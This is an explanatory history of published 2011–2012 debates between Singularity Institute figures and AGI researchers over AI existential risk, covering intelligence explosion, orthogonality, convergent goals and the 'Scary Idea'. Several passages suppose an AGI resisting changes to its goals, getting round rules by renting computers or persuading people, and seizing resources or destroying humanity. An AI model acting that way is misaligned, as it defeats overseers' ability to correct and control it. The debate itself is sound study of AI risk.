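# Published dialogues and interviews between AI risk advocates and AI researchers, 2011–2012

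## The people, the institutions and the ideas in dispute

In 2011 and 2012, two contributors to LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and its failures, published written exchanges with researchers on whether advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. Luke Muehlhauser, head of a small non-profit called the Singularity Institute, debated Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang and Bill Hibbard, who all worked on machines with broad, human-like ability. Alexander Kruel, an unaffiliated amateur, emailed a set of questions to a larger, more varied group, mostly academics, and published their answers.

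The worry about AI risk was not yet widely known among people who built AI. In a May 2011 phone call, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn said that the AI developers he had talked to did not necessarily know of the problem, according to notes he and Karnofsky edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The dialogues and interviews presented the argument to such people and recorded their replies.

### The Singularity Institute

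In 2000, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) gave the institute's mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", and called it the only organisation then dedicated to catastrophic risks from AI.

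The Singularity Institute was tiny. Anissimov (2011), in *A Brief Summary of Recent Happenings at the Singularity Institute*, listed seven staff in December 2011: Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Michael Anissimov, Anna Salamon, Carl Shulman, Amy Willey and Louie Helm. The institute had roughly $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000. It was best known for the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference that drew about 1,000 people. The staff spent only part of their time on research. Salamon and Yudkowsky were preparing a curriculum for a separate organisation that would teach rationality, and Muehlhauser and Anissimov were building a website. When a reader asked what the institute was doing about safe AI itself, Muehlhauser answered that the main effort was a document setting out the open problems, so that outsiders could work on them too.

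The institute hired Muehlhauser as a researcher in September 2011, after he had interned there for a few months, and had made him executive director by December. In his *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he said it took him nine months to go from first contact to executive director.

The institute's weak spot was its publication record. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell pressed its staff on this in February 2011. According to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011), he accepted that an AI with the wrong goals could threaten humanity's existence, but he saw few achievements that would show the institute had the right people for the job. The staff replied that they were trying to publish more, and that releasing knowledge useful for building AI could work against their mission. Muehlhauser had argued in March 2011 for writing in mainstream journals, then changed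 his mind after moving to the Bay Area. He said in the video that more people read the blog posts, and that publishing in a journal added a delay of four months to two years. He also estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", because the thinking was done but nobody was free to write it up.

Because of that backlog, critics in these debates who asked for the institute's full case in one place, as Goertzel did, could not get it.

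### LessWrong and Alexander Kruel

LessWrong, which had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month in 2011 by the institute's count, was not a neutral forum. The strategic plan listed it as a resource for the institute, a place to recruit supporters and solve problems collectively, and many regulars had learned the arguments about AI from Yudkowsky's essays there. Muehlhauser's dialogue partners were outsiders who had to deal with the forum's jargon. One reader of the debate with Wang complained that the jargon, and the links to posts explaining it, were alienating and possibly condescending.

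Kruel wrote on the forum as XiXiDu. In his standard email, which Gyrodiot (2020) reproduced in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, he told recipients that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic relationship, and was conducting an informal interview for a community blog. The series index on LessWrong lists 36 respondents. Kruel published the answers of 28 of them in ten forum posts and those of the other eight elsewhere. The respondents include AI researchers such as Nils Nilsson, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Wang is the only respondent who was also one of Muehlhauser's dialogue partners.

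Kruel also questioned the institute, submitting two of the reader questions in Muehlhauser's video. In one, he asked what work the institute would give a mathematician as able as Terence Tao who offered to work on safe AI for free. Muehlhauser named several technical problems, including how an AI should make decisions when it can edit its own decision-making code, but said the institute still lacked the researchers and funds to write up such problems in full detail.

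### The researchers of artificial general intelligence

Most AI work at the time aimed at individual tasks, such as recognising speech or translating text. A small group wanted to build one system with the full range of intelligence, and called this goal *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. An AGI could learn chess, then bookkeeping, then some biology, roughly as a person can, whereas a chess program can only play chess.

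The group had its own institutions. Goertzel, chairman of the company Novamente, had founded the AGI conference series, and Google hosted the 2011 meeting. Wang, at Temple University, was chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. Hibbard, an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had a paper under review at that journal during his debate with Muehlhauser, and he praised both the conferences and the journal as respectable outlets for the mathematical theory of the subject. Because the three partners came from one small circle, their agreement on a point is weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general thought than three independent opinions would be.

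Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard worked on different things. Goertzel's OpenCog combined several AI methods in one architecture. He estimated that the design was "maybe 50% implemented", and he paid his mortgage with applied projects in narrow AI. Wang based his system, NARS, on the idea that a mind never has enough information or time. Hibbard wrote mainly about theory and politics.

The two camps also knew each other. Institute staff planned to attend the 2011 AGI conference, and one had submitted a paper. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) defended an idea central to the institute's case. Both sides expected powerful AI, but they disagreed about what it would be like and what anyone could usefully do beforehand.

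### The vocabulary

Loosemore and Goertzel defended the idea of an *intelligence explosion*, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. If a program became as good at programming as the team that wrote it, it could write an improved version of itself, which could write a better one still, and each round might go faster than the last. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* describes this as a positive feedback loop that ends in a machine far more intelligent than any human. Kruel asked his respondents whether the rounds would speed up or whether each would be harder than the one before.

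In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky used the capitalised word "Friendly" for an AI whose design makes it benevolent, whatever its manners. A curt machine whose goals are good for people would be Friendly in this sense, but a charming voice assistant that steers its owner into debt would not.

A *utility function* is one way of writing such goals down. It gives every outcome a number, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Take a household robot that scores a cup of tea on the table at 10, coffee at 3 and nothing at 0. If one plan gives an even chance of tea or nothing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A plan that yields coffee for certain scores 3, so the robot chooses the first plan. If the function has no entry for a vase that stands in the way, the robot gives the vase no weight.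 Much of the institute's worry is about this kind of omission on a larger scale.

The robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake, is tea. A full kettle is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues only because making tea requires it. The participants called instrumental goals *convergent* if they help with almost any final goal. For example, a machine built to cure malaria and a machine built to compute the digits of pi would both do better with more computers. Both would also have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to change their final goal, since a reprogrammed machine would no longer pursue the original one.

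The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the other half of the argument. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. This is the *orthogonality thesis*, named after axes at right angles. Bostrom illustrates it with the pi machine, in a passage quoted in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. Greater intelligence alone would not give the machine a better goal. The thesis concerns which goals are possible, not which ones real engineers are likely to produce, and Goertzel focused his objection on that difference.

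*AIXI* is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. If the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the short program "repeat 01" counts for far more than a long one that prints those six digits and then switches to something else. The agent uses the weighted programs to predict what each course of action would bring and chooses the one with the greatest expected reward. No real computer can run this, because there are infinitely many programs to check and no general way to know which of them will ever finish.

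Muehlhauser treated AIXI as a standard of perfect reasoning that real machines might approximate. Goertzel admired the mathematics but doubted it would lead to a powerful working system. Wang denied that AIXI was intelligent at all, because he defined intelligence as coping with too little knowledge and too few resources, and AIXI has no such limits. Much of their later disagreement came from these different views of what counts as an intelligent machine.

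### "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import"

All three dialogues refer to one paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". Salamon and Bostrom outlined it in January 2011 in *The Intelligence Explosion*, promising to set out the assumptions that would make an explosion plausible, the evidence for them, and why it mattered. Muehlhauser later replaced Bostrom as co-author. The finished text was for a Springer volume on the singularity hypothesis, and Muehlhauser's post *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import'* linked to a preprint from 31 March 2012.

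Goertzel quoted the paper's core claims in the first of the debates, Muehlhauser and Goertzel's *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012):

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion.
3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefit.

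These claims are cautious. The first two give no figures for "substantial" and "good", and the second applies only if the first comes true. If each had a probability of 50 per cent, the chance of human-level AI being built this century and leading to an intelligence explosion would be one in four. The third is only about what "could" happen. Goertzel mostly agreed with the paper but found it a little dull, and complained that it avoided the institute's more extreme view, which he called the Scary Idea: that an AGI built without a rigorous theory of Friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity. Muehlhauser replied that he had wanted to make the basics clear first, including that the case did not depend on the inventor Ray Kurzweil's curves of accelerating change.

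The paper was perhaps less bland than Goertzel made it sound. Hibbard later quoted its claim that convergent goals suggest "the default outcome from advanced AI is human extinction", which is much stronger than "could destroy". Goertzel was commenting on 11 March, before the preprint appeared and while Muehlhauser was still revising, so Goertzel and Hibbard may have read different versions.

Salamon and Muehlhauser argued that human values are complicated and hard to specify, and that training a machine by reward and punishment may be no easier than writing the values down. A powerful machine with some other goal, they reasoned, would still seek resources, including those where people live. They therefore advised the world to speed up research on AI safety and slow down research on AI capabilities, so that safe superhuman AGI would arrive before any unsafe kind. Muehlhauser told Wang that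 nearly all the money and effort in AGI was going toward capabilities rather than safety.

### Six shared statements

Muehlhauser opened every dialogue with a list of things on which he and his partner already agreed. In substance:

1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can avoid it.
2. Merging with technology can enhance humans.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because its technologies can destroy it, people are often stupid, and they are unlikely to halt technological progress by choice.
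4. AGI is likely this century.
5. AGI will transform the world. It is a potential existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or to its whole future, but could also be the best thing that ever happens to people.
6. It will take careful effort to get good results for humanity from AGI.

The wording of the list changed slightly each time. In Goertzel's version, AGI would transform the world "completely", "after a slow or hard takeoff" (a gradual or a sudden rise to superhuman ability). By April, when Muehlhauser put the list to Wang, the reference to a takeoff was gone and "completely" had become "greatly". In Hibbard's version, the description of people as "often stupid" was replaced by the claim that they often act against their own best interests, and a "potential existential risk" became "existential and other serious risks". Hibbard asked for that last change because extinction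 worried him less than an AI that served a few powerful people and dominated everyone else.

Statement 4 is stronger than the paper, which claimed only a substantial chance. Hibbard agreed with the list but added that these were predictions and so uncertain. Wang's agreement depended on what "AGI" meant, as Muehlhauser and Wang (2012) recorded at the start of their *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*. Wang meant a system that works on roughly the same principles as the human mind, and he thought the sort of AGI he took the paper to describe would "never be built". He and Hibbard had therefore accepted the same statement about this century while expecting different machines. When Muehlhauser presented the list to Hibbard, he reported Wang's agreement but left out the condition.

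The list also gives less support than Muehlhauser hoped for changing research priorities. He suggested to both Wang and Hibbard that anyone who held these views, and who valued humanity, might be expected to favour faster safety research and slower capabilities research. But a person can hold all six and still think, as Wang did, that one can learn about safety only by building the machines, or, as Hibbard did, that nobody can slow the building down.

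### Order of events

The participants wrote the dialogues as dated messages, though the result reads like conversation. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) consists of fourteen messages exchanged over three months. The index page, *Muehlhauser Interview Series On AGI* (Muehlhauser, 2012), lists no partners beyond the three.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2011 | Salamon and Bostrom's outline of the intelligence explosion paper |
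| 2011 | Kruel begins his email interviews, which continue until 2013 |
| September 2011 | The Singularity Institute hires Muehlhauser as a researcher |
| By 11 December 2011 | Muehlhauser is executive director |
| 13 January to 11 March 2012 | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, part 1 |
| 31 March 2012 | Preprint of "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" |
| 7 to 20 April 2012 | Muehlhauser and Wang (posted 22 April) |
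| 8 April to 7 July 2012 | Muehlhauser and Hibbard |
| 11 April to 1 May 2012 | Muehlhauser and Goertzel, part 2 (posted 5 May) |

For part of April Muehlhauser was running all three exchanges at once. Goertzel let seven weeks pass between 21 January and 10 March, and then he and Muehlhauser traded four messages in a single day. Writing gave everyone time to look things up and choose their words, so a position in these texts is less likely to be a slip than one in a recorded talk. But the participants had not always read the same things. On 10 April Wang answered Muehlhauser's appeal to Bostrom's new paper by saying that he could not get access to it and would have to guess at its assumptions. Muehlhauser promised to email him a copy.

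## Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel on reasoning, goals and the case for danger

Goertzel had already worked with the Singularity Institute when Muehlhauser wrote to him in January 2012. Years earlier he had praised Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in a long time. In 2008 the institute and Novamente jointly funded the start of OpenCog, and for a while Goertzel held the title of the institute's director of research, though he directed only OpenCog. His ties to the institute weakened after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader, and he gave up the title. He told this history in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, an October 2010 blog post that also appeared on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. He remained an adviser, and the interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General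 Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011) still listed him as one.

Goertzel also had a personal reason to care about the dispute. Readers influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail so that he would not kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead with an AGI without being completely sure it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust. Much of his dialogue with Muehlhauser is therefore about what someone has to show before telling another person that their work, if it succeeded, would end the human race.

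### Probability theory as an ideal

Part 1 of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's exchange begins with reasoning in general. Muehlhauser suspected that they disagreed about how to form beliefs, partly because Goertzel had once tweeted a line by the novelist William Burroughs calling rational thought a failed experiment. Goertzel said he had tweeted it mostly because it was funny. Muehlhauser called his own method Technical Rationality. It combines the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory with psychologists' findings about how people break those laws.

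Goertzel contrasted Technical Rationality with the looser reasoning of working scientists, which he called semi-formal rationality. He said semi-formal reasoning had produced science and technology, even if it copes badly with consciousness and ethics. He said Technical Rationality had no such record, and he thought the mathematics behind it supported it less than its admirers believed.

That mathematics comes mainly from the physicist Richard Cox and the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Cox started from a few conditions that any sensible numerical measure of belief should meet, and argued that such a measure must follow the rules of probability. One condition is that if a person can reach a conclusion by several routes, every route must lead to the same number. De Finetti argued from betting. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a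 ticket worth a dollar if it does not, has implied probabilities that add up to 1.2, and will lose 20 cents either way by buying both. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and only people whose probabilities follow the rules are safe from all of them.

Goertzel called these "beautiful pieces of math" but said their assumptions fail for any mind with limited computing power. He gave Cox's condition as his example, since only a mind with unlimited computing power could make all the routes agree. He was right, because a hundred yes-or-no statements can be true or false in about a million trillion trillion combinations, far too many for a brain or a computer to check one by one for conflicts. The problem is even plainer with mathematical facts. The trillion-trillionth digit of pi is already settled, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must give a probability of either 0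 or 1 that it is a 7, but someone without time to work it out does better to say one in ten.

Muehlhauser granted that nobody has infinite computing power, but said that probability theory is an ideal finite minds can approximate. He thought science works better than faith or tradition because it comes closer to this ideal, and that scientists could do better still by coming closer. He would likewise program an AI to learn about the world using computable approximations of Solomonoff induction (the weighting of programs by their length that AIXI uses) and of Bayesian decision theory. Goertzel replied that no theorem establishes the best way to reason when resources are very scarce, and that it was an act of faith to assume one should still use the rules of probability explicitly.

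The gap he pointed to is real. In chess, for example, the perfect way to choose a move is to follow every possible continuation to the end of the game. A player with five minutes on the clock who tries this will get through only a tiny fraction of the possibilities and lose to someone with good rules of thumb. Imitating the ideal procedure can therefore take a player further from the ideal result. Muehlhauser could reply that only the result matters, and he did say something close to this about teaching people to spot their own biases: under Technical Rationality, the lessons should not be given if they would lower a project's expected value. But then Technical Rationality amounts to doing whatever works best, which gives a programmer very little help in working out what that is.

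By 21 January Muehlhauser was claiming only that these methods are provably optimal given infinite computation, with some qualifications. Goertzel had shown that this optimality does not automatically carry over to real machines, but not that anything else works better. The two men differed less on engineering than on philosophy, since Goertzel used plenty of probability himself. OpenCog reasons with Probabilistic Logic Networks, his own combination of logic and probability, and its program-learning component favours short programs for reasons he took from Solomonoff.

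Goertzel made a much weaker case for precognition and extrasensory perception. He strongly suspected that both exist and thought parapsychologists had already gathered solid data. He also suggested that controlled experiments might miss some effects because nobody knows which features of a situation they depend on. Muehlhauser asked whether Bayes' theorem stops being true when the evidence is about precognition. It still holds, and Goertzel's suggestion is flawed because if an effect may disappear for unknown reasons whenever someone tests for it, even many failed tests would hardly lower its probability.

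The argument over method mattered because the institute's predictions described an ideal agent that maximises a fixed utility function. If real machines resemble that agent only loosely, its behaviour is weaker evidence of how they would behave. Goertzel kept returning to this point in different forms until the dialogue ended.

### Turning the universe into Mickey Mouse

In his AI work, Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". On the first day, he himself raised the example of a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Such a machine would be extremely intelligent by his definition. He found the definition useful, but he also felt that this goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and he wanted an account of intelligence that explained why.

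Muehlhauser said he did not know what this harmony was supposed to mean. His own definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also leaves the goal open. If a machine's utility function gives its highest score to a universe of Mickey Mouse shapes, making them is the intelligent thing for that machine to do. He allowed that the goal is stupid by the standard of Goertzel's own goals, but said one would expect Goertzel to have that intuition.

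Goertzel accused Muehlhauser of insisting on his own view of what intelligence is, and predicted that in a hundred years the smartest beings on Earth would think it rubbish. Muehlhauser replied that his definition was only a convention and offered to drop the word "intelligence". He asked Goertzel to imagine a machine far better than people at achieving complex goals, with a utility function that Mickey Mouse shapes would maximise. He thought the machine was unlikely to change that function, because doing so would not serve its present goal, and he cited a 2008 paper on the "basic AI drives" by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

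Goertzel answered in March that such a machine might be impossible to build. He argued that pursuing an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real mind would leave much of its work to processes it does not consciously direct, as people do. Those processes would interact with the outside world and might gradually shift the machine from some goals to others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said the institute had none for the opposite view either, even though its staff, unlike him, were paid to think and write about such things full time.

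He also offered what he called a first rough stab at defining a stupid goal. On this definition, a goal is stupid if a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with it after interacting flexibly with the universe and revising its top-level goals as it gained experience. This is better than talk of cosmic harmony, because in principle someone could build several such systems and see which goals they end up with. But it does not answer Muehlhauser's question of whether a machine would ever want to revise its goals. It is also unclear why a rare goal should be a stupid one, since very few people devote their lives to mosses and those who do are not stupid for it.

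The idea that goals drift is more serious because it comes with a mechanism, but that mechanism would affect good goals as well as bad ones. A machine brought up to be kind may stop being kind if processes outside its control change its goals. Goertzel later granted most of this in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review article that shares its main title with Bostrom's 2014 book. He tended to agree that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if it could modify itself freely. He therefore needed some reason to think that drifting goals would turn out well for people. In the IEET essay he had suggested that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would discourage a machine from squashing other beings, but he was no surer of this than of its opposite.

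On 11 March Muehlhauser stopped discussing Mickey Mouse and left readers to decide. He and Wang discussed at more length whether an AGI would keep its original goals.

### The argument nobody had written down

Goertzel's wording of the Scary Idea was slightly milder in the 2010 essay, where disaster was "highly likely" rather than "almost certain". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the claim, so he put one together from what its supporters had told him. It had four parts:

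1. A mind drawn at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon move away from them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine with no respect for people's right to exist.

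Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first premise reasonably plausible. He rejected the second, arguing that human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, which suggested to him that they are robust. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of the odds of the fourth premise, which he thought would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

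His reply about values is the least convincing of these. Although a Roman senator and a modern nurse hold very different values, both have human bodies and emotions and had a human childhood. Differences between people show how much human values can vary, but they are poor evidence about a machine with none of that background. The institute's argument also had a gap here, since nobody had shown how accurately a machine must copy human values for the result to be acceptable.

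In Goertzel's summary of the argument, an AGI without a provably Friendly design will probably have a hard takeoff, which will probably produce a superhuman machine at odds with human values. Someone could accept both steps without concluding that disaster is "almost certain". If each "probably" means 70 per cent, the chance of disaster by this route is 49 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each step has to be about 97.5 per cent certain. Slower routes to disaster could add to the total, but someone would have to argue for them separately.

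#### Anna Salamon's lecture

Goertzel's best example of the problem was a guest lecture Salamon gave in 2010, in a course on the singularity that he and his father taught at Rutgers University. He paraphrased it from memory, though he told Muehlhauser that a recording was online. By his account, Salamon told the students that a superhuman AGI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random from the space of possible minds has effectively zero chance of being Friendly.

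Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He and others wanted to give an AGI a "Friendly-looking" goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, though it would tend to pursue its goals more rationally than people do. They would then bring it up in a caring way and integrate it into society. According to Goertzel, Salamon fell back on a much weaker claim, that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high enough to justify caution. He said he had had much the same argument with Yudkowsky, Vassar, Emerson, Anissimov and Tom McCabe, another supporter of the institute.

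The random-mind argument, as Goertzel reported it, fails because "at random" has no definite meaning until someone says how likely each mind is to be chosen, and engineers do not choose designs at random anyway. Almost any random arrangement of aluminium would fail to fly. This is no reason to avoid flying, but it does show that aeroplanes do not come about by luck. Similarly, the huge number of possible minds shows that an AGI will have good values only if something gives them to it. Goertzel thought that a human-like architecture and a good upbringing would do so. This was a reasonable guess, but he had never tested it on an AGI, and his phrase "Friendly-looking" leaves open the possibility that a goal system looks right but is not.

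#### Three demands and a concession

Goertzel asked the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or say that its people shared the intuition but did not yet have such an argument. A paper as careful as David Chalmers's "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" would have satisfied him, and the argument did not have to be mathematical. Anissimov had promised him a systematic argument after the 2010 essay but had not produced one. Goertzel suspected that anyone who tried to write it out would find huge holes in it, and that the institute's people perhaps already sensed this and were avoiding the job.

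Muehlhauser conceded most of this the same day. He said he too wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier, and he sympathised with Goertzel's frustration if Goertzel remembered the conversations correctly. He stated publicly that the Scary Idea was "a commonly held view at the Singularity Institute" and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after trying to formalise them. Goertzel thanked him for a "genuinely rational response".

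Muehlhauser's answer was close to Goertzel's third option, but he wrote "view" where Goertzel had asked for "intuition". The difference matters a little, because a person may have reasons for a view without having set them out properly. Still, the answer was a large admission from the head of an organisation that had existed since 2000. Without a published argument, the Scary Idea could still be true, but outsiders had no good reason to share the institute's confidence in it.

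Goertzel was less persuasive when he dismissed the weaker claim as a platitude. He had a fair complaint about people who announce near-certain doom and retreat to "non-zero risk" when asked why. But a risk can be far from certain and still be a good reason to stop. Goertzel said he would give up his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would "most probably" be destructive. A 10 per cent chance of killing everyone would not meet that condition, even though it amounts to 700 million expected deaths, given the roughly seven billion people alive in 2012.

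Goertzel replied that delaying AGI also kills people. In the IEET essay he argued that AGI could cure diseases and protect humanity from other dangerous technologies, and he joked that people who hold it back over speculative worries are killing his grandmother. Whether to delay therefore depends on how many people would die because of a delay and how much safer it would make the eventual machine, and neither he nor Muehlhauser estimated either.

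#### What Goertzel wanted to do instead

Goertzel agreed that the ethics of AGI was a very important problem, but did not expect theory alone to solve it. He wanted researchers to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and to study how they behave ethically as well as how they think. Researchers could use the results to develop a proper theory, and humanity could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build what he called an AI Nanny, a machine somewhat smarter than people that would watch over the world and prevent technological disasters. In the meantime, he worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a hard takeoff.

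Goertzel thought that proving an AI safe was close to hopeless. Nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "Friendly" into a mathematically exact goal, and a proof about a physical machine would also depend on the current laws of physics, which physicists may revise. He also expected any intelligent system with realistic resources to be partly unpredictable. GOLEM, his own design for a self-modifying AI that might keep its original goals, would need far too much computing power to be practical, but he considered it greater progress toward Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published.

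The plan depends on early systems staying at the level of toddlers and butlers long enough for people to study them. Goertzel recognized this and expected that they would. A supporter of the Scary Idea would object that one of them might rapidly become far more capable before people had studied it enough. The two sides therefore disagree about method because they disagree about how quickly early systems could advance.

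Muehlhauser and Goertzel had a smaller disagreement about the AI Nanny. Muehlhauser and Salamon had suggested in their paper that the builders of a Nanny would probably first have to work out how to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrites itself. Goertzel thought this was unnecessary, because a Nanny could be well above human intelligence without a design that encourages radical self-modification. Muehlhauser answered that an advanced AI would want to improve itself whatever its designers intended, since a better version would be better at reaching its goals. He was again relying on Omohundro, whose argument the two agreed to discuss next.

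### Possible minds and the minds people will build

Goertzel ended part 1 by saying that Omohundro's drives would hold only in a world of separate AIs competing for resources. He doubted that the future would look like that, and suggested one alternative, a "mindplex", which is a network of minds with less individuality than people have. In part 2, which began in April, Muehlhauser agreed that such a competition was unlikely but said that the argument had never depended on it. His was the stronger argument here, because Bostrom's pi machine would benefit from more computers even if it had no rival. Competition would explain why machines that seek resources outlast the others, but a machine can also come to seek resources simply by working out what would help it.

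Muehlhauser preferred Bostrom's version of the argument, in "The Superintelligent Will", and asked which parts of it Goertzel rejected. Goertzel first said that the orthogonality thesis might be true, but that he did not care what was possible "in principle". He proposed replacing it with an *interdependency thesis*, which holds that intelligence and final goals depend on each other in subtle ways in the real world, so that each level of intelligence makes some goals much more likely than others.

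The two theses are compatible, because Bostrom's is about what is possible and Goertzel's is about what is likely. A coin can land heads a thousand times in a row, but that is too unlikely to plan for. However, the interdependency thesis is reassuring only if it specifies which goals greater intelligence makes more likely. If very intelligent machines tend to have certain goals, those might be kind ones, or they might be whatever goals suit the armies and companies that pay for the machines. Goertzel gave only one example, that a superintelligence would be very unlikely to have a really stupid goal.

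He applied this to Bostrom's pi machine. He said that calculating pi is a simple operation that does not need a superintelligence, so a superintelligence built to do it and connected to the world would probably end up with some "less idiotic" goal. He was surely right that nobody would choose to build such a machine, but a simple goal can still require enormous resources. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the machine would never finish and could always use another computer. Bostrom's point was that a goal like this is probably easier to program than human welfare. Goertzel remarked that Bostrom gave no evidence for this, but that is not evidence against it.

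#### How wide is a wide range?

Bostrom's second thesis, on convergent instrumental goals, was that some means would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel agreed that such means exist but rejected the inference that many agents are likely to pursue them, which seemed to him to assume that something like natural selection would produce the agents.

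Muehlhauser tried to supply the missing step on 19 April. He wrote that an intelligent system does more than follow fixed rules for each situation. It plans how to reach its final goals, so if resources would help, it will plan to get them. Rules that forbid this would not hold for long, because a superhuman machine would see that it could do better by inventing a way around them. If its designers told it never to buy computers, for example, it might rent some or persuade a person to buy them.

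Goertzel's next reply was his best in the dialogue. He pointed out that "a wide range" of goals is not "nearly all feasible" goals, and that the AGIs people actually create may have goals outside that range. Suppose extra resources would help with 900 of a thousand feasible final goals, which is a wide range. If engineers pick all their goals from the other hundred, none of their machines will have this reason to gather resources. Muehlhauser had explained why a planner with one of the 900 goals would seek resources, but he had not addressed which goals engineers would pick, and he never answered the objection.

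More resources and staying switched on seem to help with most of the goals that people are likely to give an AGI. A machine that runs a company, fights a war or looks for a cure for cancer can do more with more money and computers, and it can do nothing once someone has switched it off. The exceptions are mostly limited tasks, such as making one cup of tea and then stopping. Goertzel did not name a goal that anyone would pay for and that extra resources would not help achieve. Without such examples, his objection shows only that the inference is not certain.

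However, an agent can want resources without taking them from people. A hospital, for example, buys its electricity. An AGI with the values Goertzel hoped to teach might want a larger computer, ask for one, and accept a refusal. A machine's convergent goals are dangerous only if its final goals give too little weight to the people in its way. Salamon and Goertzel had failed to settle in 2010 whether an AGI's final goals would do so.

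Muehlhauser did address that question in the same message. To avoid the word "intelligence", he asked Goertzel to think of a superhuman AGI in terms of its *optimization power*, roughly its ability to make the world match its preferences across many kinds of environment. He wrote that such a machine would "almost certainly" aim at something other than what humans want, because what humans want is complex and fragile and humans themselves are confused about it. A machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would do so by whatever means necessary. This argument is better than the one about random minds because it applies to machines whose designers mean well. But it shows only that designers can easily get the goal wrong, not that they almost certainly will, and Muehlhauser gave no further argument for the stronger claim.

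Goertzel replied that seeing a superhuman mind as an optimization power was like a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog would be partly right but would miss most of what people do. The comparison is good, but it does not favour his side. A dog that knew only that humans eat would still know something important about the danger they pose to other animals, such as cows. If people understand a superhuman mind as poorly as dogs understand people, then Goertzel could no more predict that it would be benevolent than Muehlhauser could predict that it would not be.

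#### Reason and intuition

On 1 May Muehlhauser said that the exchange had reached diminishing returns. He referred readers to Bostrom and Omohundro and gave Goertzel the last word. Goertzel compared intuition to a puppet-master pulling the strings of reason. He thought the institute's people shared strong intuitions, but whenever they built a rational argument for one of them, the conclusion was much weaker than the intuition. He said the same of his own faith in OpenCog.

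| What the holder felt sure of | What the holder could argue for, according to Goertzel |
|---|---|
| An AGI without a theory of Friendliness will almost certainly kill everyone | A superhuman AGI might plausibly kill everyone |
| Intelligent agents strongly converge on certain goals | Some goals are useful to a wide range of agents |
| OpenCog can reach human-level intelligence and, with a proper upbringing, will be benevolent | OpenCog might plausibly reach that level, and might turn out benevolent |

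This was generous, and it is probably the fairest description of the debate that either man gave. But the weak claims in the right-hand column are compatible, since OpenCog might turn out benevolent even if a superhuman AGI might also kill everyone. Someone who sets aside the intuitions and accepts only what the arguments support still has a reason to be careful.

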